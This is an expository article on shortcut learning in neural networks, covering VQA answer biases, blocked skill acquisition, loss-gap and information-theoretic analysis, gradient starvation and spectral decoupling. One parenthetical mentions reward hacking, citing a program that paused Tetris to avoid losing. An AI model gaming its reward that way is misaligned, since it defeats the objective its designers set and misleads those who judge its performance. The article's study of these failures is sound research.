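# When shortcuts stop trained models from learning harder skills

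## What a shortcut is, and what it means to block a skill

Shortcut learning happens when a machine-learning model finds an easy way to score well on its training data without the ability its designers wanted it to learn. A well-known example comes from visual question answering, in which a program gives a short answer to a question about a photograph. VQA, a widely used dataset for this task, had about 204,000 images and 614,000 questions. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) reported that "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those beginning "How many". On questions beginning "Do you see a", a program could score 87% by always answering "yes", without using the rest of the question or the image. "Yes" was so often correct because people wrote the questions while looking at the images, and people rarely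 ask about a clock tower when they can't see one.

Goyal and colleagues also tested a model that received only the questions. It scored 48.21%, while the best model that also received the pictures scored 60.36%. The problem persists in newer models. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) reports that a text-only model scored 55.3% on questions about chest X-rays, while the best model that received the scans scored 68.8%. These scores don't show whether a model trained on such data also learns to use the pictures, which is harder to determine.

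### Shortcuts and intended skills

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard account. It treats a trained model as a decision rule, a mapping from inputs to outputs, and sorts the possible rules by which data they work on. A shortcut works on the training data and on new examples from the same source, but fails on examples from a different source. The intended solution works on those as well.

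In their toy example, a small neural network sorts pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, stars always sat in the top right or bottom left of the picture, and moons in the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these data: go by shape, count the white pixels (the moons are smaller), or go by location. The network learned location, and when stars and moons turned up elsewhere, it did no better than random guessing. Nothing in the training pictures indicated that the designers wanted it to go by shape rather than location.

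A *shortcut*, then, is a strategy that earns a good score on the training data without the skill the task was meant to teach. The *intended skill* is the harder ability that would also succeed where the shortcut fails. (When the score is a reward for behaviour, people usually speak of reward hacking, as with the program that paused Tetris to avoid losing.)

*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) gives a more formal definition that is narrower than the one above. It splits the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part carries information about the answer that the core part lacks, but in deployment it does not. In the stars-and-moons data, shape determines the answer, so location adds no information and would not count as spurious under this definition. The broader definition is more useful for studying blocked skills because it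 includes redundant cues like location, where the data contained everything a model needed to learn the harder rule.

### The vocabulary of training

Training a model means lowering its *loss*, which is how far its outputs are from the right answers, averaged over the training examples. A strategy that is right on most examples lowers the loss a lot, whether or not it uses the intended skill. The *loss gap* is the difference in training loss between the best model that uses only the shortcut and the best model overall.

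A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training. The *gradient* describes how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, and each training step moves all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss. *Training pressure* is the size and direction of the updates that would build the intended skill. A *feature* is a property of the input that a model can compute and use for its answer, such as the position of a star or the opening words of a question. Networks represent features as patterns of activation in their inner layers.

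Large models are trained in stages. *Pretraining* comes first and uses a very large, general dataset. A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), while an image classifier typically learns to label a large photograph collection such as ImageNet. All later training is *post-training*. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model sees examples paired with the desired answers, and the updates make those answers more probable. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR, the model produces its own responses, a program checks the final answers, and the updates make responses that end in a correct answer more probable. A correct answer earns the same reward however the model reached it. GRPO, a common RLVR method, scores each sampled answer against the others sampled for the same question.

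*Pass@k* is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. It can be much higher than ordinary accuracy: a model with a 2% chance of solving each problem on every attempt has a pass@1 of 2% and a pass@100 of about 87%. A *distribution shift* is a change between training data and test data, such as from cows on grass to cows on a beach. Researchers often use distribution shifts to look for shortcuts because the change can make a shortcut fail.

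### Four histories behind one failure

If a model does well until a distribution shift breaks the shortcut, its low score after the shift does not by itself prove that the shortcut kept it from learning the real skill.

A network may have a skill and not use it. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a network to tell waterbirds from landbirds on composite pictures in which every waterbird had a water background and every landbird a land background. On test pictures that paired both kinds of bird with both backgrounds, accuracy on the worst combination was 38.4%. When the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network reached 94%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained on grey backgrounds from the start. So the network could already tell the birds apart, but the background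 had more influence on its final decision. The network had been pretrained on ImageNet, however, and much of its skill with birds may have come from that.

A shortcut may also only delay the skill. *Complexity Matters* (2024) finds that networks learn the shortcut and the intended feature at the same time but at different speeds, and that an easier shortcut slows the learning of the intended feature more. Even a shortcut about as complex as the intended feature can slow it substantially. If such a run stops early, the model will have learned little besides the shortcut.

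A model can also lose a skill it already has. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter model that takes images and text for 400 steps of RLVR on geometry questions with diagrams. In two runs, its score on the geometry test rose from 0.175 to 0.436 and 0.453. Its accuracy at finding a named point in a plot and reading its coordinates started at 0.455, rose a little, then fell to 0.407 and 0.413. These scores measure only the model's answers, so they can't show whether the ability was gone or had only stopped showing. *Freeze then Train* (2022) examines the features inside image classifiers. When the intended feature predicted the label less reliably than the shortcut did, ordinary training left the network with worse features for the intended task than it had after pretraining.

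In the remaining case, the skill never forms. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained small networks on strings of 32 binary digits. Half of each string contained an easy clue to the label, and the other half contained a hard one, which a network could extract only by combining digits in a non-linear way. The hard clue agreed with the label 90% of the time. When the easy clue was almost useless, the networks relied on the hard one. Once the easy clue agreed with the label 80% of the time, they preferred it, even though the hard clue was more accurate. Hermann and Lampinen could reliably recover the hard clue from a network's inner layers only when the network was using it.

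This last history counts as *blocked acquisition* only if the same model learns the skill when the shortcut is absent. Without that condition, the term would also cover skills the model fails to learn because they are too hard or have too few examples in the data, and we would wrongly blame the shortcut. Psychologists also use the term "blocking" for a related effect in animals, which Geirhos and colleagues mention in passing. Once an animal has linked a flash of light with food, it sometimes fails to link a new and equally reliable cue with the same food.

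The claim that a model "never learns" a skill can easily be stronger than the evidence supports. *SynIB* (2026) argues that models with several kinds of input fit the dominant single-input signals first and never learn to combine the inputs. Its remedy is to penalize answers that stay confident after one input has been corrupted, which raises accuracy on examples that require combining inputs. The gain could mean that the skill had been blocked, but it could also mean that the model would have learned the skill later, or had already learned it and wasn't using it.

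### Telling them apart

The most direct test of whether a shortcut blocks a skill is to train a matched model without the shortcut. Ye and colleagues did this with plots of labelled points and questions such as what the x-coordinate of the lowest point is, so that the model had to find the point before reading its position. One group of models trained on the plots alone, and another trained on the same plots with a caption from which the answer could be worked out. Both groups ended up earning nearly the full reward for correct answers. After 30 steps, the experimenters tested both groups without captions. The first group had gained 0.323 in accuracy and the caption group 0.120. The shortcut thus prevented nearly two thirds of the learning, and real cases may often be partial in this way. Thirty steps is also a short run, and the caption group might have caught up later.

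A shortcut blocks a skill only if the model could learn that skill without the shortcut. Before introducing any shortcut, *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics* (2026) confirms that both of its network designs can learn the task from shortcut-free data.

A matched model cannot show that its own data were free of shortcuts. In *Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning*, Shin, Kim and Kim (2026) took a set of multiple-choice questions about video clips and removed every question their model could answer from the text alone in all three tries. Fine-tuning on the remaining questions still raised *text-only accuracy*, the accuracy when the model gets the text and no video, from 19.3% to 49.8%. The filter had removed the regularities the model could already use but left others it could still learn.

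The picture quiz has the same weakness. Goyal and colleagues built a balanced version of it, in which most questions come with two similar pictures that call for different answers. On the balanced test, the best model scored 54.22% after training on the original data and 56.08% after training on a similar amount of balanced data. The gap of less than two points suggests that the skewed data did little to limit what this model learned. But a model without pictures still scored 41.47% after the same balanced training, so the balanced data used as the control still left plenty of room for the shortcut.

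Longer training can help distinguish a skill that is delayed from one that is permanently blocked. In a toy simulation, *Intervention, Not Shared Latents* (2026) finds that extra training moves a model off the shortcut as long as the correlation behind it is 0.95 or lower. At a perfect correlation, extra training makes the model rely on the shortcut more. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) trained one-layer networks for 15,000 passes over the data, and they stayed on the shortcut, with accuracy between 0.01 and 0.20 on examples where it pointed to the wrong answer. Networks with more capacity stopped relying on it. This looks like a permanent block in the small networks, but they may have been too small to learn the task even without the shortcut, and only a matched run without it could settle the question. No finite run can prove that a model would never learn a skill, and a very long one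 can erode a skill the model had earlier, so it helps to measure at several points during training.

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on a frozen network's internal activations to test whether they contain a feature in readable form. Kirichenko and colleagues used one on pictures made of two stacked halves, with an easy digit on top and something harder below. When the top half always matched the label, the networks scored 0% on the worst group of mismatched pictures. The probe still recovered the lower half with high accuracy when it showed another digit or a piece of clothing. It did not when the lower half showed cars and trucks, much the hardest of the three, and only that case looks like a skill that never formed. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) add in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* that the quality of the features depends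 heavily on the network's architecture and pretraining, so a probe result for one model may not carry over to another.

A probe can succeed on a network that lacks the skill, and it can find only a weak trace of a skill the network has. Hermann and Lampinen decoded letter shapes from an untrained network with over 60% accuracy, where chance was 4.3%. A successful probe therefore means little until one runs the same probe on an untrained copy of the network. It also doesn't show that the network can use what the probe finds. A weak trace, meanwhile, doesn't show that the skill is missing. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports that an easy feature takes up most of a network's representation even when the network learned the hard one first.

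Withholding an input shows how much of a score a model can get without it, but not what the model does when the input is there. In the video quiz, fine-tuning raised text-only accuracy by 30.5 points, but it raised accuracy with the video by 40.5 points, from 49.1% to 89.6%, so the video added more after fine-tuning than before. In *Modality Fault Lines* (2026), all 14 models score between 9.2 and 22.8 points above chance from text alone, and roughly 45 to 55 points above chance with all inputs. A blank input can also act as a clue. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that an empty half-picture resembles a "1" more than a "0", because a "1" has fewer white pixels. *ASTERISM* (2026), which tests 23 models on questions about several images, replaces hidden images with uniform grey but keeps their number, order and size, so that at least the layout stays familiar.

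Sampling many answers can reveal a skill that rarely shows in a single answer, but it also gives lucky guesses more chances to succeed. On a four-option question, blind guessing produces at least one right answer in 16 tries about 99% of the time. To account for guessing, Ye and colleagues drew 16 answers to each question with the picture and 16 without, then compared the success rates. On their coordinate plots, the rate without the picture averaged 0.003, so a correct answer was very unlikely to be a guess. Sixteen failures are weaker evidence that the skill is absent, since a model that succeeds once in a hundred tries would still fail all 16 about 85% of the time.

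## Why partial success can remove the pressure to learn more

In the experiment with captioned plots, models learned much less about reading the plots when they could work out the answers from the captions. The usual explanation is that a model which already answers most questions correctly has little to gain from a harder method. Spelled out, the argument has four premises, and each needs its own kind of evidence:

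1. The model learns the cheap strategy first. To show this, one has to test the model often and early, because nobody can work out the order from a finished model.
2. The cheap strategy earns most of what there is to earn. This calls for a measurement of the loss gap.
3. Updates shrink as errors shrink. The evidence here would be measurements of the updates themselves, in the parts of the network that would carry the harder skill.
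4. The errors that remain do not point clearly to the harder skill. One would have to check whether the updates from different leftover errors add up or cancel out.

If all four premises are true, the model keeps using the shortcut and doesn't acquire the skill. People often state the argument as if the second premise were enough by itself. An exact formula gives how much the shortcut leaves unearned, so one can check how much that premise establishes without the others.

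### Simple patterns come first

Networks tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying models throughout their training, reviews the evidence. Networks first use differences between the average inputs of each class, then how pairs of input values vary together, and only later more complex patterns. A language model's predictions first follow how common each token is overall, then which token came just before, and then which two came before. *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) notes that the same order appears with longer training and with more data. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes an older result in which networks relied on a simple feature even though a more complex one separated the classes by a wider margin.

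*Position* also suggests another possible explanation for these results, which is that networks may favour patterns that appear disproportionately often, and in most datasets those are the simple ones. The distinction would matter for a cue that is simple but rare, but not for a shortcut like answering "tennis" to every question about sport, where the pattern is both simple and common.

Models that take images and text also tend to rely on the text first because they are usually built on a language model. After long pretraining, that language model is good at guessing answers from questions before it has learned anything from the images.

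### How much the image is worth

In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) study models that answer questions about pictures they haven't been shown. They trace this behavior to the training loss and give a formula for how much a model could still gain beyond what such guessing achieves.

The loss is *cross-entropy*, measured in *nats*. For each question, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the right answer. The loss is 0 when that probability is 1, 0.693 when it is one half, and 1.386 when it is one quarter.

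*Entropy* is the lowest average loss that anyone could reach by knowing the true odds and nothing more. If an answer A has probability p(a) of being a, the entropy is

H(A) = −Σ p(a) ln p(a).

Four equally likely answers have an entropy of ln 4, or 1.386 nats, and a certain answer has an entropy of zero. *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions* (Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen, 2024) defines the *conditional entropy* H(A|Q) as the entropy of A that remains on average once you know Q. Here A is the answer, Q is the question and V is the image.

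The proof starts with a model that has some fixed information, such as a particular question. Suppose that, given this information, the answers have true probabilities p and the model assigns them probabilities r. Its average loss is then the entropy of p plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p(a) ln(p(a)/r(a)). The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when r equals p. So the model's loss is lowest when it matches the true probabilities, and that lowest loss is the entropy of p.

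A model that uses both the question and the image can match the odds given both, which brings its loss down to H(A|Q,V). A model that ignores the image has to give the same probabilities for a question whichever picture comes with it. The best it can do is to match the odds given the question alone, for a loss of H(A|Q). Subtracting one from the other gives Proposition 1 of Ahmed and colleagues:

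loss gap = H(A|Q) − H(A|Q,V) = I(A;V|Q).

The right-hand side is the *conditional mutual information*, which is how much information the image adds about the answer once the question is known. Ahmed and colleagues call it "text-sufficiency", which is confusing because it grows as the text becomes less sufficient. *Estimating Conditional Mutual Information for Dynamic Feature Selection* (2023) had already proved the identity for the general case of adding another input to a classifier.

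The proposition assumes that the model can represent any set of odds, and it concerns the average over all the questions the data source could produce, not a particular training set. It shows that when the gap is small, a model that ignores the image has a loss close to the best possible, so you can't tell from a low loss whether a model uses it. Ahmed and colleagues add that the proposition doesn't show that training will end at a model that ignores the image.

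The formula also does not distinguish good evidence from bad. *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (2026) makes this objection to training methods based on mutual information, and mentions models for detecting sarcasm in video that had learned to rely on canned laughter. The laughter carries information that the words lack, so a model could close much of the loss gap by detecting the laughter without understanding sarcasm.

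### Why accuracy does not measure the gap

If a quiz has four options per question and the picture always determines the answer, then H(A|Q,V) is zero and the gap equals H(A|Q).

In one version, which we call the split quiz, the text alone is enough to answer 80% of the questions and gives no help with the rest. A model that ignores the pictures gets the 80% right and guesses a quarter of the remaining 20% correctly, so its accuracy is 85%. Its loss is zero on the questions the text answers and ln 4 on the others, so the gap is 0.2 × ln 4 = 0.277 nats.

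In the other version, which I'll call the hunch quiz, the text never settles the answer. On every question, it makes one option 90% likely and the other three 3.3% likely each. A model that always follows the hunch is 90% accurate. Its loss is −ln 0.9 = 0.105 nats when the hunch is right and −ln 0.033 = 3.401 nats when it is wrong, so its average loss is 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 3.401 = 0.435 nats.

Text-only accuracy is higher on the hunch quiz, but the loss gap there is more than 1.5 times as large as on the split quiz. Accuracy ranks the two quizzes in the opposite order, because the pictures raise it by 15 points on the split quiz and 10 on the hunch quiz. Accuracy would be the right measure if training counted only whether answers were right or wrong. *A Brief Introduction to Machine Learning for Engineers* (2017) explains that the lowest possible error rate would then take the place of entropy.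 Cross-entropy, however, also depends on how confident the model is in its answers.

Knowing the accuracy does narrow the gap down to a range. Researchers have worked out many such limits, and *Arimoto-Rényi Conditional Entropy and Bayesian M-ary Hypothesis Testing* (2017) lists a good number of them. The best known is Fano's inequality, which *Bayesian Error Based Sequences of Mutual Information Bounds* (2014) writes as

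H ≤ H(Pe) + Pe ln(M − 1),

where Pe is the error rate, M is the number of options and H(Pe) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability Pe. With four options and 10% errors the limit is 0.435 nats, so the hunch quiz has the largest gap possible at 90% accuracy. The smallest comes from a text that settles 80% of the questions and narrows the rest to two equally likely options, which gives 0.2 × ln 2 = 0.139 nats. Two datasets with the same text-only accuracy can therefore differ by a factor of three in what the pictures are worth.

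Lucky guesses make it harder to tell how many questions in real benchmarks can be answered without the picture. Ahmed and colleagues gave five models 4,751 questions from ten sources without the pictures, and at least one model answered correctly on 46% of them. On the multiple-choice questions the figure was 61%, but five models guessing at random would have reached 70%. On open-ended questions, where luck hardly helps, it was 17.5%. Adding the pictures raised average accuracy by only one point on a set of medical exam questions, but by 77 points on DocVQA, a set of questions about scanned documents. Ahmed and colleagues warn that these results don't estimate the loss gap. The results do suggest that the premise that a shortcut earns most of the score holds for some tasks and fails badly for others.

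### From errors to updates

Even if the gap is small, showing that this leads to weak updates is harder than it looks.

A model that chooses among fixed options gives each one a score and converts the scores into probabilities. After each question, training raises the right option's score in proportion to one minus its probability, and lowers each wrong option's score in proportion to that option's probability. The push on the right option is therefore 75 times as large when its probability is 0.25 as when it is already 0.99.

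On the split quiz, the model soon makes no errors on the 80% of questions that the text settles. Those questions then produce almost no updates, although their pictures could have helped to build the visual skill. Ahmed and colleagues rely here on earlier work on gradient starvation, in which the learning signal for other features falls once one feature classifies the examples correctly. On the other 20% of questions, the push stays at 0.75, as strong as it was at the start of training, when all four options looked equally likely. The average error has become small only because the model now gets most of the questions right.

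The shortcut has in effect removed four fifths of the useful examples. That should slow the learning of the visual skill, perhaps by a factor of about five, but it doesn't explain why the learning would stop.

Small gradients don't always mean small updates, either. Most large models train with Adam or one of its variants, which divide each parameter's gradient by its recent typical size. A small gradient that keeps the same direction from batch to batch can therefore still move a parameter a long way, while a large one that keeps changing direction moves it very little. The argument depends heavily on its last premise, because the effect of the leftover errors depends mostly on whether they produce gradients in a consistent direction.

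Suppose the question is "What colour is the bus?" and the text leaves red, blue, green and white equally likely. A picture of a red bus pushes the score for "red" up by 0.75. Pictures of a blue, a green and a white bus each push it down by 0.25. If nothing inside the network responds to the bus's colour yet, the four pushes act on the same parameters and cancel out. But if some feature is active only for red buses, the connection from that feature to "red" gets only the upward push and grows steadily.

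The same leftover errors can give one network a clear training signal and be close to noise for another, depending on what features each already has. A network with no useful features still gets some signal, since random features respond slightly differently to different colours. But that signal is faint at first, and it may be very faint for a skill that takes several steps, such as finding a word on a page and then reading it.

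A large network can also eliminate its leftover errors by memorizing the answers to individual training questions. Once it has memorized the hard 20%, those questions also stop pushing it to learn the harder skill. Proposition 1 doesn't cover this possibility because it concerns the average over all possible questions, which no network can memorize.

### Testing the argument on zero, small and large gaps

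The argument is strongest when the gap is exactly zero. *MinShap* (2026) proves that leaving out an input does not worsen predictions only if the answer is independent of that input once the others are known. *PerturBot* (Liu, Sima and colleagues, 2026) describes how training data for robots can come close to this. In recordings of successful tasks, the gripper always lifts after closing on an object, so a robot can predict the lift perfectly without looking to see whether it is holding anything. After ordinary fine-tuning, the paper's robot failed 82% of 50 trials that tested whether it would lift after an empty grasp. More recordings of the same kind wouldn't help, because the robot would still never see a case in which looking made a difference. Because the data contain no reason to learn the skill, explaining the failure requires no account of how training unfolds.

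A small gap is a different matter, because its cost recurs with every example. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat a network as if it were compressing its training data. The total cost of a rule is

complexity of the rule + N × excess loss per example,

where N is the number of training examples and the excess loss is how far the rule falls short of the true odds. A simple rule is cheaper when N is small. A harder and more accurate rule becomes cheaper once N exceeds the difference in complexity divided by the difference in loss. If the visual skill cost 10,000 nats more to describe than the text-only strategy, it would pay for itself after about 36,000 examples on the split quiz and about 23,000 on the hunch quiz. On this theory any gap above zero is enough in the end.

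Marty and colleagues tested the theory on pictures of handwritten digits, which the network had to classify as smaller or greater than 5. The colour of the digit was an easier cue to learn than its shape, but usually a less reliable one. In a second set-up, a coded watermark at the edge of the picture was more reliable than the digit but harder to learn. The researchers trained new networks on datasets of many sizes and recorded the sizes at which the networks switched from relying mainly on one cue to another. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

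This is good evidence, with some reservations, against the idea that a small gap blocks a skill permanently. The experiments varied the amount of data, not the length of training. Marty and colleagues also estimate a rule's complexity from how much data the network needs to learn it when the other cues are scrambled. A skill that a network can barely find therefore counts as very complex, and the theory doesn't explain why it is hard to find. Finally, in the watermark experiment, networks given enough data switched from the digit's shape to the watermark, so the pressure to close the last of the gap led them away from the intended skill.

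The argument is hardest to defend when a model leaves a large gap open. In *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, Ge, Li and Qiu (2026) trained language models that take in raw patches of pixels, with no separate network to process the image first. During training, they measured the loss on the same text with the real picture and with a plain grey one of the same size. The rise in loss with the grey picture shows how much the model gets from the real one. On images of documents, one model's loss fell by 0.83 nats between 1 billion and 40 billion training tokens, but using the grey picture never raised the loss by more than 0.11 nats. Nearly all the progress therefore came from predicting the text better without relying on the picture.

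The model could have improved a lot by reading the documents, even though its result looks like a case of an easy strategy earning most of the score. Ge and colleagues trained the same model on the same data with SigLIP 2, a pretrained image network, in front of it. With SigLIP 2, the picture reduced the loss by 0.82 nats. On digits that a model had to read off a document, the picture raised accuracy from 62% to 90%, compared with a gain of two or three points for the models without SigLIP 2. After 40 billion tokens, the model without SigLIP 2 had achieved very little of the improvement available from reading the documents. Doubling the share of training on document text made no real difference.

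The gap in Proposition 1 compares two ideal models, but these measurements come from a single trained model given a blank grey picture, an input it has never seen before. *VIG* (2026) points out that such measurements can be negative, although the true gap never is, and *Multimodal QUD* (2026) notes that they also depend on how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Ge and colleagues repeated the measurement with the picture of a different document instead of the grey one. The values were 0.89 nats with SigLIP 2 and 0.09 without, so the contrast doesn't come from the grey picture.

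Both models faced the same data, so the size of the gap can't explain why the plain model learned so slowly. They differed in the features they started with. This fits the bus example, in which a network that already responds to letter shapes gets a consistent push from every misread word, while one that doesn't gets mostly noise. Confirming this mechanism would require measuring the updates, not just the loss.

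The plain model was not permanently stuck, either. Ge and colleagues also measured *layout information*, the part of a picture's value that disappears when they shuffle its patches. This includes anything a model gets by reading. On documents, it reached only 0.04 to 0.07 nats by the end of training in their own models. In three publicly released families of models that also lack a separate image network, it was between 0.53 and 0.76 nats and had risen during training.

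## How an easy feature slows the learning of a harder one

*Gradient starvation* is the fall in learning signal for other features once one feature already classifies the examples correctly. It makes precise the premise that updates shrink as errors shrink, so we can calculate how much an easy feature should slow a harder one and compare the result with what networks do. Besides delaying or blocking a harder feature, an easy one may cause *suppression*, where the network has the harder feature but uses or represents it less than it would have without the easy one.

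### One error signal for two features

Consider a network that sorts examples into two classes by giving each one a score, which should be positive for one class and negative for the other. The *margin* m of an example is how far its score lies on the correct side of zero, so a wrong answer has a negative margin. The usual loss for this task, the logistic loss, is ln(1 + e^−m). The learning signal from an example is proportional to the steepness of that curve:

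1/(1 + e^m).

When a two-class network is trained with logistic loss, the probability it gives the wrong class scales every update from an example, including updates to the parts of the network that would carry a harder feature. This factor depends on the margin, which is the right class's score minus the wrong class's. It is 0.5 at a margin of 0, when the network is undecided, and 0.018 at a margin of 4, when the network gives the right class a probability of 98%. Once the easy feature has brought an example to a margin of 4, that example contributes about 28 times less to learning the hard feature than it did at the start.

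Suppose a network computes its score by adding the contributions of an easy feature and a hard one, both of which always point to the right class. The easy feature's signal is three times as large. Each training step therefore changes its weight three times as much, and a given change in that weight moves the score three times as much, so the easy feature's contribution grows nine times as fast. When the margin reaches 4, the easy feature supplies 3.6 of it and the hard feature 0.4. With the hard feature alone, the same amount of training would have produced a margin of 1.63.

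In this model, the hard feature keeps growing, but more and more slowly. It contributes 1.63 to the margin only when the total margin is 16.3, and by then each extra unit of margin takes about 2.7 times as long as the one before. Reaching that point takes about 200,000 times as much training as the hard feature would have needed alone. In theory the model would eventually learn the hard feature, but no real training run would last long enough for that to happen.

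All this depends on the easy feature never being wrong. An example with a margin of −4 gives a learning signal of 0.982, as much as 55 examples with a margin of 4 combined, and this keeps the network from becoming very confident in a feature that often fails. If the easy feature is right with probability p, and the network's confidence in it matches that accuracy, the average signal settles at 2p(1 − p). That is 64% of the starting signal for a feature that is right 80% of the time, 19% for one that is right 95% of the time, and 4% for one that is right 99% of the time. If the hard feature's mistakes are unrelated to the easy one's, the hard feature's learning signal falls to the same fraction of its starting value and then stops shrinking.

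An easy feature should therefore slow the learning of a harder one only mildly, unless the easy feature is almost always right. This fits the toy simulation in *Intervention, Not Shared Latents*, where extra training didn't help once the correlation was perfect.

### Frequent features and head starts

The term "gradient starvation" comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018). The paper used it to describe an effect of frequency more than difficulty, in which the most frequent features in a dataset keep a network from learning others that are rarer but just as informative.

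The theory covers a network with one hidden layer. The input and output weights each grow at a rate proportional to the other, and the factor 1/(1 + e^m) slows both. Learning is therefore slow at first, speeds up, and then levels off. Under some further assumptions, the time a class needs to reach a given accuracy is inversely proportional to its share of the examples, so a class with 90% of them takes about a ninth as long as the other. Larger inputs speed up learning in the same way.

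In a network with a hidden layer, a feature's contribution to the margin grows faster the larger it already is, so a head start matters more. Suppose the small model's two features sit in separate hidden units and each initially contributes 0.01 to the margin. When the margin reaches 4, the hard feature supplies only 0.07 of it, compared with 0.4 in the model without a hidden layer. The hard feature would reach 0.4 only once the easy feature contributed 640, and logistic training would never get that far. With a hidden layer, the hard feature is therefore blocked permanently for all practical purposes, at least when the easy feature is never wrong.

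The proofs make the strong assumption that two examples resemble each other if and only if they belong to the same class, and the exact solution treats each class as one example repeated many times. Tachet des Combes and colleagues acknowledge that these simplifications leave out much of what happens in deep networks. They also find starting points from which a network fails even without a competing feature. If a hidden unit starts out inactive on an example, that example never updates the unit's input weights. Someone who looked only at the finished network might blame a shortcut for this failure, but a matched network trained without the shortcut would fail too.

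They also compare the logistic loss with the *hinge loss*, which gives a signal of constant size until an example reaches a set margin and no signal after that. This constant signal lets a model solve the task much faster. The small model would still learn little of the hard feature, however, because the easy feature would supply nine tenths of the required margin and the hard feature one tenth, and then the signal would stop.

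### A reduction that training does not undo

*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) turned the idea into a definition and a theorem, starting from a simple example. A network with 500 hidden units has to separate two classes of points in a plane, which form interlocking crescents. In one version, no straight line separates the crescents, and the network learns a curved boundary that follows their shape. In the other, a slight shift leaves a narrow gap between them, so horizontal position alone separates the classes. The network then uses only horizontal position, and its boundary runs very close to some of the points.

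The same network learns to use vertical position in the version where horizontal position is not quite enough, but not in the version where it is. Longer training, weight decay, dropout, batch normalization, the Adam optimizer, a different architecture and different coordinates all failed to bring back the curved boundary. This is good evidence of a lasting block, but the problem is tiny, and what the network fails to learn, a better-placed boundary, is much simpler than a skill like reading a chart.

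For the theorem, Pezeshki and colleagues describe each feature by two numbers. Its *strength* s is how strongly the feature shows up in the data as the untrained network encodes them, and the network's *response* z is how much its outputs follow the feature. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if making feature 1 stronger lowers the response to feature 2 at the end of training:

dz₂*/d(s₁²) < 0,

where the star marks the value at the point where training has nothing left to gain. The theorem states that this holds whenever feature 1 is the stronger one and the two features are coupled, which means that they partly share the same examples.

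The loss in the theorem includes *weight decay*, a penalty on large weights, which turns the delay into a lasting reduction. In the small model with a penalty coefficient of 0.01, the hard feature alone would settle at a margin of 3.36. With the easy feature present, the total margin settles at 5.24, of which the hard feature supplies only 0.52. The signal from the well-classified examples is then too weak to raise the hard feature's weight any further against the penalty. More training changes nothing because the loss is already at its minimum.

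The theorem describes suppression at the end of training and doesn't cover how long learning takes. The response to the weaker feature falls but need not reach zero. The proof covers two classes and two features, and it uses an approximation that requires the coupling to be small. It also assumes a network so wide that its features hardly change during training. The hard feature therefore already exists when training starts, and training only determines how much weight it gets. This means the theorem can't describe a skill that a network has to build from parts, which is the kind of skill a shortcut is most often said to block.

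### What spectral decoupling repairs

Their remedy, *spectral decoupling*, replaces the penalty on large weights with a penalty on large scores. The loss for each example becomes

ln(1 + e^−m) + (λ/2)m²,

where λ sets the size of the penalty. In the equations for training with ordinary weight decay, the signal from one example depends on the signals from others that share its features. Under the new penalty these terms cancel, and each example's signal depends only on its own margin.

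The effect also follows from the formula, because the loss is now lowest at the same margin for every example (3.36 if λ is 0.01). Raising the scores of points far from the boundary beyond this margin doesn't reduce the loss, and points close to the boundary have to reach the same margin. Horizontal position alone can't achieve this for the crescents, because it gives low scores to the points near the gap. The network has to use vertical position as well, and with spectral decoupling it did learn the curved boundary.

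The same formula suggests that spectral decoupling would do little when the easy feature gives every example the same score. One suitable weight on that feature would then bring every example to the ideal margin, and training would not push the network to learn anything else. In the small model, the split between the features would stay at nine to one. Spectral decoupling helps when the easy feature works better on some examples than on others. Pezeshki and colleagues report that it also improved accuracy and robustness on more realistic tasks.

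Starvation can help when new data contain the same dominant feature, because ignoring the weaker ones can keep a network from fitting chance patterns in its training set. Tachet des Combes and colleagues had already suggested that this might partly explain why neural networks generalize so well.

### Reliable features and available ones

Two properties matter when features compete, which later work by Hermann and colleagues calls *predictivity* and *availability*. Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the right answer, and availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input. The margin argument mostly concerns predictivity, because it is about how much signal is left after the network has learned a feature of a given reliability. Availability largely determines which feature the network learns first.

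*Simplicity bias* is the tendency of networks to settle on simple rules when more complicated ones would fit as well or better. One proposed reason is that many more settings of a network's parameters produce simple rules than complicated ones. Hermann and Lampinen cite *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, a paper by Shah and colleagues from the same year, which observed that models may prefer simple features even when harder ones are more reliable. Simplicity bias is compatible with gradient starvation because it concerns which feature a network picks up, while starvation concerns what then happens to the others.

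Hermann and Lampinen tested availability with pictures of a single object that had one of ten shapes, one of ten textures and one of ten colours. They trained two standard image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet-50, on pictures in which two of these properties each determined the label perfectly, then used probes to see which properties they could still read from the upper layers. When both properties in a pair determined the label, the networks represented colour much better than shape, and shape much better than texture. Colour was also the easiest of the three to read from the untrained networks, and texture the hardest. In this experiment, where both properties were equally predictive, the networks ended up better at representing the one that was more available before training.

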